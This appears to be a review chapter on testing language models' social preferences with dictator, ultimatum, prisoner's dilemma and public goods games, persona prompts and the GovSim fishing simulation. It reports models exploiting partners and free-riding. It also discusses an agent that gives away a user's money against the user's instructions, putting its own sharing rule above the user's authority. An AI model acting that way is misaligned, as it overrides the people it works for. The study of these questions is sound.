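In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a responder who accepts s dollars out of $10, where s is less than 5, gets a utility of s − α(10 − 2s), where α is the weight on getting less than the other player. Refusing gives a utility of zero, so the responder refuses if α is greater than s/(10 − 2s). Refusing $2 shows that α is at least 1/3, refusing $3 that it is at least 3/4, and refusing $4 that it is at least 2. Dictators who keep more than half reveal nothing about α, because they never get less than the other player.

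A responder may refuse a low offer because they dislike having less than the proposer or because they want to punish the proposer for being greedy. An experimenter could separate these motives by having a random device choose some of the offers. A responder who refused $2 from a person but accepted it from the device would be reacting to the proposer's intention. As with a dictator's gift, it is unclear whether a language model loses anything by refusing $2.

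### Ten models at five stakes

Polachek and colleagues had ten models play both games with sums of 20, 200, 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 rupees. They based the design on a 2011 experiment by Andersen and colleagues with 916 villagers in Northeast India, in which the largest sum was 20,000 rupees, worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. The researchers also told each model that it already had either no money or 493 rupees. They ran each condition 150 times, for 3,000 answers per model.

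The table gives the average share of the money that each model gave or offered, weighting the five stakes equally.

| Model | Given as dictator | Offered in ultimatum game | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.3% | 18.8% | +15.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 37.4% | +15.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.1% | 45.3% | +11.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.1% | 24.9% | +9.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | 3.7% | +3.7 |
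| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.0% | 36.7% | −4.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.8% | 1.5% | −5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 46.2% | 34.7% | −11.5 |
| GPT-4 | 48.8% | 22.5% | −26.3 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 34.6% | 5.1% | −29.5 |

(The text of the study names GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, but its list of model identifiers has GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, so it is unclear which versions produced these two rows.)

Polachek and colleagues conclude that the five models with positive gaps reasoned strategically and that the other five failed to distinguish between the games. But these gaps are averages, and some varied widely with the stake. GPT-5.1's gap was 4 points at 20 rupees, 30 points at 2,000 and 1 point at 200,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half in every dictator game at 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees, but 20% in every one at 2,000. It offered 40% in the ultimatum game at 2,000 rupees, so its gap at that stake was positive even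 though its average gap was not.

This pattern is hard to attribute to a stable concern for the other player. People in the Indian experiment offered a smaller share as the stakes rose, from 24.2% at 20 rupees to 12.1% at 20,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose ultimatum offers fell each time the stakes rose, and it never offered more than 6%.

The wording may also explain some of the negative gaps. Both prompts included advice that a minimal offer would earn the model the most money. The ultimatum prompt gave a longer argument for this, which was that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount. GPT-4 gave 49% as a dictator and offered 22% as a proposer, possibly because of the longer argument. The instructions for human participants contained similar advice, which is probably one reason why people offered only 19% on average.

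Models also responded to details that should matter little. Telling a model that it already had 493 rupees lowered the offers of GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 by about 15 points each, whereas wealth had no significant effect on people's offers. The prompts began with an instruction to respond as if human, and repeating it at the end raised Kimi K1.5's offers by 30 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 7.

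DeepSeek-R1 wrote out its reasoning before answering. In one example with 20 rupees, it recalled that people often reject offers below 20%, considered several amounts and settled on 5 rupees to be safe. This is the same kind of calculation as in the $10 example, and it does not consider the responder's welfare. No model played the responder, so the study does not show which offers these models would refuse.

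### When a selfish player cooperates

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can punish selfish play by defecting in later rounds, much as the responder in an ultimatum game can punish it by rejecting the offer. Suppose a player earns 5 points by defecting against a cooperator, 3 from mutual cooperation, 1 from mutual defection and 0 by cooperating with a defector. After each round, the game continues with probability δ. The partner cooperates until the player defects, then defects in every later round.

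A player who always cooperates expects to earn

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A player who defects from the start earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of

5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as profitable if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so the condition is δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 1/2, the game lasts two rounds on average, so a selfish player can have reason to cooperate even when the game is expected to be short.

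The threshold depends on the partner's strategy. A partner who plays tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. The player can defect once, then cooperate in the next round to restore cooperation, and earn 5 + 0 over two rounds instead of 3 + 3. Steady cooperation is at least as good for the player only if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3. If δ is 0.6, the same selfish player always cooperates with the unforgiving partner but exploits the one who plays tit-for-tat.

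An altruist who counts the partner's points as fully as their own cooperates whatever δ is, because cooperating always produces more points in total. With a cooperator, it produces 6 points rather than 5, and with a defector, 5 rather than 2. Above the threshold, altruists and selfish players can behave identically for hundreds of rounds, so more rounds do not by themselves reveal altruism.

Self-interest and concern for the partner can both lead a player to cooperate in a repeated game, but self-interest gives no reason to cooperate once the future no longer matters. If both players know which round is the last, a selfish player defects in it, because the partner can't retaliate. Neither player can then gain future cooperation by cooperating in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. People rarely follow it all the way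 and tend to cooperate until the end is near. Cooperation in a known final round is therefore better evidence of concern for the partner than cooperation in earlier rounds, although an agent might also cooperate there because it has lost track of when the game ends.

### A partner who defects once

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two older OpenAI models play two-player games for ten rounds, and told the models the number of rounds in advance. They scored each model by dividing its points by the most it could have earned. GPT-4 had the highest overall score, 0.854. It scored 0.871 in prisoner's dilemma-type games and 0.798 in games where players gain by choosing the same option but prefer different ones.

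The researchers also programmed simple partners for the models to play against. One defected in the first round of a prisoner's dilemma and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, even when the researchers reworded the prompt or renamed the options.

GPT-4's continued defection could be a grudge, but it also earned more points. Mutual cooperation earned 8 points per round and defecting against a cooperator earned 10, so GPT-4 could get 90 points in the last nine rounds by defecting and 72 by cooperating. When Akata and colleagues told it in advance that the partner would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds. Because GPT-4 had been warned of the defection, exploitation is a more plausible explanation than a grudge in that version.

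GPT-4 started cooperating again when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. In an earlier version of the study, posted under the same title (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), it did so from the third round. People also become more forgiving when they know this. Since the payoffs hadn't changed, GPT-4's unforgiving play depended on what it was told about the other player and was not a fixed rule.

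In a second game, each player earned points only if both chose the same option. GPT-4 got 10 points when both chose its favourite and 7 when both chose the partner's. The partner alternated between the two options, as people often do. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so the players matched only half the time.

GPT-4 earned an average of 5 points per round this way, when it could have earned 8.5 by alternating with its partner. It had noticed the partner's pattern, and when the researchers asked it to predict the next move, it was right from the fifth round on. Asking for a prediction before each choice improved its coordination. GPT-4's seemingly selfish play was therefore a failure to adapt rather than evidence of greed, since it could predict the partner's moves but did not use those predictions unprompted.

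These models are several generations old, and even at the time they did not all play alike. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts GPT-4's unforgiving play with the surprisingly cooperative play of Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 in longer, 100-round games. Those games come from *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), which paired models with partners that defected at different rates.

### Free-riding by reasoning models

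*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied groups of seven agents over 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and could contribute to a shared pot, which was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among the seven. A contributor therefore got back only about 0.23 tokens for each token contributed.

Before contributing, each agent chose one of two institutions. Only one let members spend a token either to give another member one token or to take three from them. The prompts did not state a goal, so free-riding agents were not following an instruction to maximise their points. The agents could not talk, and their identifiers changed every round.

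The researchers classified an agent as a free-rider in any round where it contributed 5 tokens or fewer. The human data come from a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues.

| Players | Mean contribution (out of 20) | Free-riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | near 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
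| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

The models in the last five rows were trained to reason at length before answering, and they contributed less than the others. Reasoning may not have caused the free-riding, because the two groups of models also differ in other training. Comparing o3-mini at different levels of reasoning effort gives a more controlled test, and its average contribution rose with the amount of reasoning. This trend is also uncertain, because the high-effort result comes from a single run, as does o1-preview's. At low and medium effort, o3-mini mostly contributed about half of its tokens in every round, which looks more like a fixed rule than free-riding.

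The agents' stated reasons complicate the contrast further, because in one round the most generous model in the study, Llama 3.3 70B, gave largely selfish reasons for contributing everything. In that round, o1-mini said that it contributed nothing to maximise its own payoff. Llama said that a larger pot would raise its own payoff, which is mistaken because each contributed token returned much less than a token. It also gave a strategic reason, that its contribution might influence how others rewarded it.

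To enforce cooperation, people punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that the models may not understand deterrence. Alternatively, some models may have had little reason to punish because they rarely met a free-rider. Llama's groups had no free-riders, so its low rate of punishment is little evidence of how it would treat one.

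### Why steady contributions are hard to interpret

People playing public goods games without punishment tend to contribute about half of their tokens at first and then less and less. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compares this decline with the behaviour of six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The working draft covers 360 combinations of model size, sampling settings, training and wording.

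Teo's groups of four played ten rounds with 20 tokens per round. In the published human data he used, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The models' average contributions rose at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round.

Teo's explanation draws on level-k theory, which classifies players by how many steps ahead they reason. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, and so on. He argues that a model retrieves a level of reasoning it associates with a type of game and keeps using it, without revising its beliefs as the game goes on.

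Steady contributions alone don't show that agents ignore what others contribute. Teo separately asked the models how much they would contribute at different average contributions by the others. The 32-billion-parameter model contributed 0.47 to 0.70 more tokens for each extra token from the others, close to the range for people who cooperate conditionally (0.5 to 0.7). Agents that respond this way can still keep their contributions steady. Suppose every agent contributes 6 tokens plus half of the others' previous average. If they all start at 10, they contribute 11 in the next round, then 11.5, and approach 12. If they contribute 2 tokens plus half of the average instead, they go from 10 to 7 to 5.5 and approach 4. Agents in both groups respond equally strongly to each other, but contributions decline as they do among people only in the second group.

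The tests that varied the game's length are more convincing. The 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had a known number of rounds. But it still contributed its usual amount at four of the five sampling temperatures when the prompt made clear that a round was the last. A player who valued contributing for its own sake would have no reason to contribute more in an open-ended game, and a selfish player who looked ahead would have contributed nothing in the last round. Both results fit Teo's view that the model associates open-ended games with cooperation without working out what the end implies.

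This may not apply to larger models. Teo notes that more capable models in another benchmark stopped cooperating in the last round. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) also report a shift towards defection at the end of ten-round games played by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. They multiplied every payoff in their prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10. This does not change the condition under which a selfish player would cooperate, because both sides of the inequality scale by the same factor, but the models' cooperation still varied with the size of the payoffs.

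### Equal scores from different strategies

An experimenter can distinguish a player who always cooperates from one who plays tit-for-tat only by varying the partner. With a partner who always cooperates, both players earn 3 points per round and their records are identical. Over 30 rounds with a partner who always defects, the player who always cooperates earns nothing and the tit-for-tat player earns 29 points.

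In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) argue against judging models by average scores. They had five small open-weight models play 30-round prisoner's dilemmas with generous and extortionate partners. The strongly extortionate partner defected first and never cooperated in the round after the model defected. After the model cooperated, this partner cooperated with probability 0.69 or 0.54, depending on the partner's own last move. The generous partners cooperated first and always cooperated after the model did.

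Jung and colleagues subtracted each model's cooperation rate with extortionate partners from its rate with generous ones. The difference was 0.53 for Qwen3-8B and 0.33 for a small version of DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models. It was close to zero for Gemma 3 12B and for Olmo 3 7B, which is also a reasoning model. Llama 3.1 8B cooperated slightly more with the extortionate partners (−0.12). It was also more likely to cooperate after a partner had exploited it than after mutual cooperation.

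Jung and colleagues describe such behaviour as passive compliance that leaves a model open to exploitation. But here a model earned more by cooperating than by defecting. If it always cooperated with the strongly extortionate partner, it would earn about 1.9 points per round in the long run, while the partner earned about 3.7. If it always defected, both would earn 1. Refusing to cooperate therefore resembles rejecting a low ultimatum offer, since the model gives up some of its own earnings and the partner loses more. A cooperative model could be passive, or it could be accepting an unequal split because it earns more that way.

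The researchers attribute defection by reasoning models to short-sightedness. In one example, Qwen3-8B assumed that its partner would cooperate with probability p. It calculated that cooperating would earn 3p and defecting would earn 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1, and concluded that it should defect. The reasoning is correct for a single round but ignores how the model's choice affects p in later rounds.

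To test this explanation, Jung and colleagues reminded Qwen3-8B that the best choice for one round may not produce the highest total score. The difference between its cooperation rates with generous and extortionate partners then rose from 0.53 to 0.80, mainly because it kept cooperating with the generous ones. Its cooperation with extortionate partners still collapsed, although cooperating would have scored higher. The model may have been punishing them, or it may not have learned that cooperation was the better choice, because a model that retaliates early rarely sees such a partner cooperate.

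One sentence changed the model's strategy without changing the payoffs, so its earlier defections are poor evidence of what it values. The prompt also told the models to maximise their total score, so a model that sacrificed points for its partner would have disobeyed its instructions.

In another test, the models played single rounds with strangers. Some prompts said that future partners would see the model's choice, and others said that the choice was anonymous. The reasoning models cooperated 12 percentage points more often when the choice was public, and the other two models 4 points more often. The test is similar to the double-blind dictator game, and the result suggests that the reasoning models cooperated partly because their choices could affect their reputation.

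### What a fixed payoff table leaves out

Repeating a game and varying the partner lets experimenters study behaviour that doesn't occur in a dictator game, such as whether an agent returns cooperation, forgives a mistake, gives up some of its own payoff to punish a free-rider or adapts to a partner's habits. These behaviours depend on the agent's beliefs as well as its values, so the experiments are most informative when researchers also vary what the agent knows, as Akata and colleagues did when they told the model that the other player might make mistakes.

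In all of these repeated games, however, each round offers the same payoffs as the last. In the game by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, a group that had contributed nothing for 14 rounds, earning 40 tokens each per round, could still contribute everything in the fifteenth and earn 52 each. Its past selfishness had reduced its earnings in those rounds, but not what it could earn later. By contrast, agents that overfish a lake for 14 months may have nothing left to share in the fifteenth.

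The rules also state how each choice affects everyone's payoffs, so these games can't show whether a well-meaning agent would do harm at the lake by misjudging the effects of its catch.

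## Whose values are measured: the model's, an assigned character's or the user's

When a language model gives away half of $10, the choice could reflect the model's usual behaviour, a character that the prompt told it to play, or the wishes of a user whose money it is dividing. Researchers ask four different questions about such a choice and often merge them:

- How does the model act by default, when nobody has given it a character or a client?
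- How well does it play a persona, which is a character whose traits or background the prompt describes?
- How closely do its choices match those of people?
- How well does it act on behalf of a user?

Each question has its own standard, so the same equal split can be a success on one and a failure on another.

| Question | Standard | Equal split of $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Default behaviour | Choices across a range of neutral prompts | Evidence of a disposition to share, if it recurs |
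| Playing a persona | What the description implies | Right for a fair-minded character, wrong for a ruthless one |
| Matching people | The choices people make | Too generous, since people give less on average |
| Acting for a user | The user's instructions and interests | Right if the user asked for a fair division, wrong if the user asked to keep as much as possible |

Confusing these questions could lead a developer to reject a fair assistant because it gives more than people do, or lead a social scientist to choose a model for a simulation because it is generous.

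### Characters with a background

In *Can Machines Think Like Humans*, Ma (2026) had models play the dictator game as randomly generated characters. Each character had nine demographic traits, such as age, education and household income, and one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. Ma also varied the sum of money, the relationship between the players, and whether the dictator could take money as well as give it. The models were GPT-4o and several sizes of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3, which were recent when Ma first posted the study in 2024.

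If a model plays these characters realistically, its gifts should vary with their traits as people's gifts do. Ma compared the models with earlier human experiments on 14 factors, which covered both the characters and the set-up of the game. Llama 3.1 405B matched the human pattern on ten factors and GPT-4o on only two.

The effects of the characters' traits followed no clear pattern across model families or sizes. Characters with higher incomes gave more when a Llama or Gemma model played them, but less when a Qwen or Phi model did. Extraverts gave more than introverts when Llama 3.1 405B played them, but less when Llama 3.1 70B did. The situation had more consistent effects. Most models gave more to friends than to strangers, and gave less when they could take as well as give.

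In a second version, Ma asked the models to predict what a person with a given background would do. GPT-4o still matched the human pattern on only four factors, so its low score in the first version did not come only from resistance to playing characters.

A description such as "a married nurse aged 45" does not specify her generosity, so a low score in this test does not show that a model ignored its persona. The model can only be compared with how similar people behave on average, so the test measures human likeness at least as much as role-play. Ma suggests that GPT-4o's result may come from developers' efforts to remove stereotypes. A model that gives the same amount whatever the character's gender or race is a poor stand-in for a human population, but developers may want that behavior in an assistant.

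The results for some small models are also fragile, because Ma analysed only the trials in which a model calculated the payoffs correctly. These were 96% of the trials for Llama 3.1 70B but 5% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Characters with a stated degree of selfishness

*When artificial minds negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2026) used descriptions with much more detail about how a character should act. Seventeen open-weight models played the ultimatum game as characters at five levels of the Dark Factor of Personality, a trait psychologists use to describe how far someone pursues their own interests at others' expense. The character at the lowest level put fairness before personal gain, while the one at the highest pursued its own interests ruthlessly. Proposers had €40 and could offer either €20 or €8, and responders decided whether to accept €8.

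The models' share of equal offers fell from 91% at the lowest level of selfishness to 17% at the highest. Among people grouped by their scores on the same trait, it fell from 90% to 34%, so the models exaggerated the human pattern. In a smaller test, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 always offered half at the two lowest levels and never did at the other three. So an equal offer from GPT-5.1 in this experiment is evidence about the character it was playing.

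Responders behaved differently, accepting €8 in 69% of cases at the lowest level, 92% at the middle level and 75% at the highest. Their explanations followed the descriptions much more closely than their decisions did. At each higher level, they talked less about fairness and more about personal gain. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the models adopted their characters' language without a corresponding change in motivation.

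However, different characters can have reasons to make the same choice. A kind responder might accept €8 because refusing would cost the proposer €32, and a greedy one might accept because €8 is better than nothing. The most selfish character might even refuse, since it was described as someone who may enjoy others' suffering. The acceptance rates are therefore weak evidence that the models failed to play their characters.

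In a further test with five models, the researchers wrote the expected choice into the descriptions. The most selfish responders were now described as seeing no value in costly punishment, and the fairest as feeling compelled to respond to unfair treatment even at a cost. The correlation between selfishness and acceptance went from −0.29 to +0.46, compared with −0.31 among people. With these descriptions, the models followed their instructions more closely but resembled people less. According to the study's introduction, more selfish people accept unfair offers more often, but its reported results show the reverse.

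### Characters that never take hold

In a long simulation, a model has to adopt a character and then keep it. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) tested these two steps separately. They based about 1,200 characters on respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. Each character had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values.

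Three models played these characters in about 3,900 conversations on topics such as water limits for farmers and unemployment benefits. After each conversation, the program gave the agent a summary for the next one. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged which values each character had expressed, so the percentages are approximate.

| Model | Expressed assigned values at the start (strict) | Expressed assigned values at the start (lenient) | Drifted later (strict) |
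|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% |

Under the strict standard, a character assigned to one side of a scale had to lean clearly towards that side. The lenient standard also accepted a balanced position. "The start" means a character's first two conversations.

Most failures had therefore happened before the agents had much experience that could change them. An experimenter who checked only for drift would have found little wrong, although over half of the characters did not express their assigned values by the strict standard. The low drift figures also somewhat understate drift, because Atif and colleagues compared the first two conversations with the whole history, which includes those two and averages only about six conversations.

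A persuasive speaking style raised the odds of failure three- to fivefold. The researchers assigned styles at random, so the style itself probably caused much of this effect. They suggest that an instruction to persuade leads a model to fall back on generally acceptable arguments instead of those its character would use.

Moderate characters were the hardest to preserve. The share with balanced positions on both scales fell from 20% to between 7% and 13%, depending on the model, while the share with traditional and survival values rose from 10% to between 18% and 39%. Atif and colleagues attribute this shift to a tendency of the models. The topics may also have contributed, because someone with moderate values who discusses unemployment benefits will naturally talk about economic security, and the judge could mistake this for survival values.

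Removing the demographic details and leaving only the assigned values seemed to help. The share of characters who passed the strict standard rose to 71% for GPT-4o, 68% for Gemini and 39% for Gemma. But this test used only 82 characters, spread evenly over the combinations of values, so it probably had a smaller share of moderates than the main experiment. Some of the improvement could come from the easier mix of characters.

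If a simulated society of supposed altruists turns selfish, the reason may be that many of its members never acted altruistically. Researchers can check this by testing whether each agent acts on its assigned values before the simulation begins.

### Why matching people is a different goal

Social scientists have good reason to want agents that match people, because a simulated population is useful for predicting how donors will respond to an appeal only if its members are as generous, and as varied, as real donors. In Ma's experiment, most models' gifts clustered at nothing and half, whereas about 42% of the people in Engel's data chose an amount other than nothing, half or everything.

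*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared 12 open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters with published human results. A model counted as a match if its average was reliably within a margin of the human average. The margin was 5 percentage points for dictator gifts and ultimatum offers, and 10 points for contributions to a public good.

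| Measure | Human average | Models that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Gift in the dictator game | 28% | 0 of 12 |
| Offer in the ultimatum game | 40% | 1 of 12 |
| Public goods contribution, first round | 50% | 8 of 11 |
| Public goods contribution, last round | 15% | 0 of 11 |

By this standard, a model that always splits the money evenly misses the target by 22 percentage points in the dictator game and by 10 in the ultimatum game. A match is also limited evidence that a model behaves like people, because these tests compare averages. A model that offered exactly 40% every time in the ultimatum game would pass, although people's offers vary.

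The target for the last round of the public goods game shows why human likeness is a poor measure of good values. Agents that begin by contributing half can hit it only if their contributions fall to about 15%, as people's do. Groups of Gemma 2 9B agents missed the target by raising their contributions from 50% to 99%, while groups of Qwen3 32B agents missed it by cutting theirs from 15% to nothing. A researcher who knew only that both models missed the target could not tell which was more cooperative.

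The choice of human comparison group also matters. Bin Tareaf notes that the human data come mostly from university participants in Europe, North America and Israel, and that ultimatum offers vary substantially between cultures. Ma makes a similar point about the dictator game and adds that the models' training data overrepresent the same societies. A model could therefore differ from these averages and still resemble people elsewhere.

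An agent may also act like a person for reasons that are hard to identify. In one version of the ultimatum game, Bin Tareaf gave responders 40 points if they refused, so a responder who wanted only points should have refused every offer below 40. Qwen3 32B refused offers of up to 30 out of 100 but accepted 33 and 37. Its threshold was close to the one of about a third that researchers commonly report for people in the ordinary game. Bin Tareaf concludes that the model was reproducing a memorised threshold.

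Mild altruism could produce the same choices. Suppose that a refusal leaves the proposer with nothing, and that the responder gives the proposer's points a weight of w. The responder then accepts an offer of s if

s + w(100 − s) > 40

Accepting 33 requires w to be above 7/67 (about 0.10), and refusing 30 requires it to be below 10/70 (about 0.14), so a responder with a weight between these values would behave as Qwen3 32B did. Changing the payment for refusal would help to distinguish altruism from a memorised threshold, because only an altruist's threshold would change with the payment.

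### Giving away a user's money

When an agent divides a user's money, the user, not the agent, bears the cost of any generosity.

Niszczota and Antoniou asked a representative British sample of 1,153 people to rate how appropriate it would be for a dictator to choose each whole-pound division of £10. The dictator was either a person or an LLM to which a person had delegated the decision. The researchers wanted to measure shared norms, so they paid a bonus to participants whose rating matched the most common one.

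Participants rated the equal split highest for both kinds of dictator. But they rated the LLM's choice as less appropriate than a person's for every gift from £0 to £7, with a difference of about 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1 for the equal split. Since they rated the LLM lower even for the choice they considered best, some may have objected to the delegation itself. The difference was larger for low gifts than for high ones, and nearly twice as many participants considered giving away the whole £10 the most appropriate choice for an LLM as for a person.

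In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated refusals in the ultimatum game. They judged an LLM's refusal on a person's behalf to be no less appropriate than the person's own. They seem willing to let an agent enforce fairness, even though each refusal costs its user money.

These participants were judging as bystanders, and a user may want something else. In Engel's data, only about one person in six gave exactly half, so an agent that always gave half would give a different amount than most users would. Some of those users might be glad, because people do not always live up to the norms they endorse, but others would lose money they had meant to keep.

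Whether the gift is generous or disloyal depends on what the user authorised. An agent that gives half is doing its job if the user asked for a fair division, but it is being disloyal if the user asked it to keep as much as the rules allow. An agent that objects to that instruction could say so or decline the task, which would at least leave the user free to decide.

The hardest case is when the user has not said how to split the money. An equal split is defensible, because most people would expect others to approve of it, but asking the user would usually be better. The dictator game does not let the agent ask, so it does not test something a conscientious representative would often do.

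An experimenter can distinguish agents that look identical in the ordinary game by keeping the recipient the same and varying who owns the money and what the owner tells the agent to do. An agent that gives away half of its own $10 but keeps all of a user's money when the user tells it to may care about the recipient and also respect the user's authority. An agent that gives half in both cases puts its rule about sharing above the user's instructions.

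### Whether a model has a default

The best argument that models have dispositions of their own is that their behaviour can stay stable when prompts change. In the experiments by Einwiller and colleagues, DeepSeek and Claude stayed close to an equal split under various system prompts, sums and units. The models in Bin Tareaf's benchmark were more sensitive to a prompt's content than to its form. Presenting the same information in another form, such as laying out a persona as a table, changed behaviour significantly in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the content, such as by assigning a selfish persona, did so in 56 of 111.

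A model's tendencies can also show through the characters it plays. Among the responders in the study by Ferraz and colleagues, differences between models accounted for 42% of the variation in acceptance, while the character's level of selfishness accounted for only 4%.

The best argument against the idea that a model has a default is that it never acts without a prompt, and even "You are a helpful assistant" assigns it a role. Ferraz and colleagues had to instruct the model not to adopt a character even in the condition without one.

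Some features of a prompt have no neutral version. For example, a prompt that offers two actions has to list one first. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Qwen3 14B's cooperation rate fell from 85% to about 27%. Neither order is more natural, so calling either rate the model's default would be arbitrary. An instruction to reason step by step, which many researchers would consider harmless, reduced Qwen3 8B's cooperation rate from 100% to about 1%.

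This objection rules out only a default that exists apart from every prompt. People never act outside a situation either, and we still call someone honest if they tell the truth in many different situations. A researcher who claims that a model has a default likewise has to state which prompts the claim covers and report how much the results vary among them. By this standard, Claude 3 Haiku had a default in the dictator game, while Qwen3 14B had none in the prisoner's dilemma.

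Even if a model's default behavior is stable, it may change in deployment. GPT-5.1 went from always offering half to never doing so when its assigned character became moderately selfish. A company that gives its agent a persona, or tells it to bargain hard for customers, should therefore test the agent with those instructions in place.

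## Simulations with fixed rules and a measurable social dilemma

In some simulations, explicit rules determine how each action changes the environment, so researchers can calculate the best outcome the group could reach. They can then measure how far the agents fall short of it and how much each agent's actions harm the others, almost as easily as they can measure gifts in a dictator game.

### Why test agents over time

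The argument for such simulations has three steps:

- Deployed agents will act repeatedly among other agents and people.
- Temptation, norms and retaliation arise only when agents interact.
- A test with a single, isolated choice therefore leaves out what matters.

Agents that share computing power or an energy reserve would fit the claim about repeated action, because whatever one agent uses today is unavailable to the others tomorrow. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) give these examples in *Draining the Energy Commons*, but they claim only that many deployments might be like this. Other agents handle one request at a time and never interact with another agent. For an agent that decides whether customers get refunds, a single choice resembles the work more closely than a simulated year of fishing does.

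Temptation, norms and retaliation can all arise in a one-shot game. A dictator who could keep $10 is tempted to do so, people bring norms about sharing into the laboratory, and a responder can retaliate by refusing a low offer. But a one-shot game leaves out temptation that grows as others cheat, norms that a group works out for itself, and restraint that an agent learns after others have punished it.

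A single well-designed choice might reveal an agent's values more clearly than a long simulation, because behaviour in a long simulation also depends on foresight and arithmetic, which a dictator game does not require. However, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, criticise earlier studies for relying on single-shot tests that neglect how prosocial behaviour changes over time.

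Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues offer a better reason for dynamic tests, which is that some harms do not appear in any single response. Suppose four agents each request enough electricity for the night. Each request is reasonable, so an evaluator who read them one at a time would find nothing wrong, but together they drain the reserve. This is a good reason to test groups of agents before deploying them, but a weaker reason to think that such tests reveal values, because a group can fail this way whatever its members care about.

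### A lake with five fishers

The best-known simulation of this kind is GovSim, which *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduced to study how language models manage a shared resource. In its fishing scenario, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see one another's catches and can discuss them freely. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses permanently. Each run of the simulation lasts at most 12 months.

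A full lake can supply 50 tons a month, or 10 tons per agent, because the 50 tons left behind double to 100. Suppose that each agent takes 12 tons instead:

- In the first month, they catch 60 tons. The remaining 40 double to 80.
- In the second month, they catch another 60. The remaining 20 double to 40.
- In the third month, they want 60 tons but find only 40, and the stock is gone.

Each agent ends up with 32 tons, but could have had 120 over the year by taking 10 a month. An excess of two tons per agent is enough to destroy the lake, and would be easy to miss in any one month's figures.

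The lake is a social dilemma because an agent can gain by overfishing if the others then cut their catches to restore the stock. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons in the first month while the other four take 10 each. The stock falls to 80. If everyone then takes only 6 tons in the second month, the lake recovers to 100, and all five can return to 10 tons a month. Over the year, the greedy agent catches 126 tons and each of the others 116. But if the group instead holds the stock at 80 by taking 8 tons each per month, the greedy agent catches only 108, less than the 120 it would have caught by taking 10 every month. As in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a selfish agent may therefore hold back because of how it expects the others to respond.

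### How the first models managed the lake

Piatti and colleagues also wrote two mathematically equivalent scenarios, one in which shepherds share a pasture and one in which factory owners pollute a river. They ran each scenario five times per model and tried to write prompts that encouraged neither cooperation nor greed.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Average total per agent (about 120 if managed well) |
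|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen 110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Eight other models | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20.0 to 24.0 |

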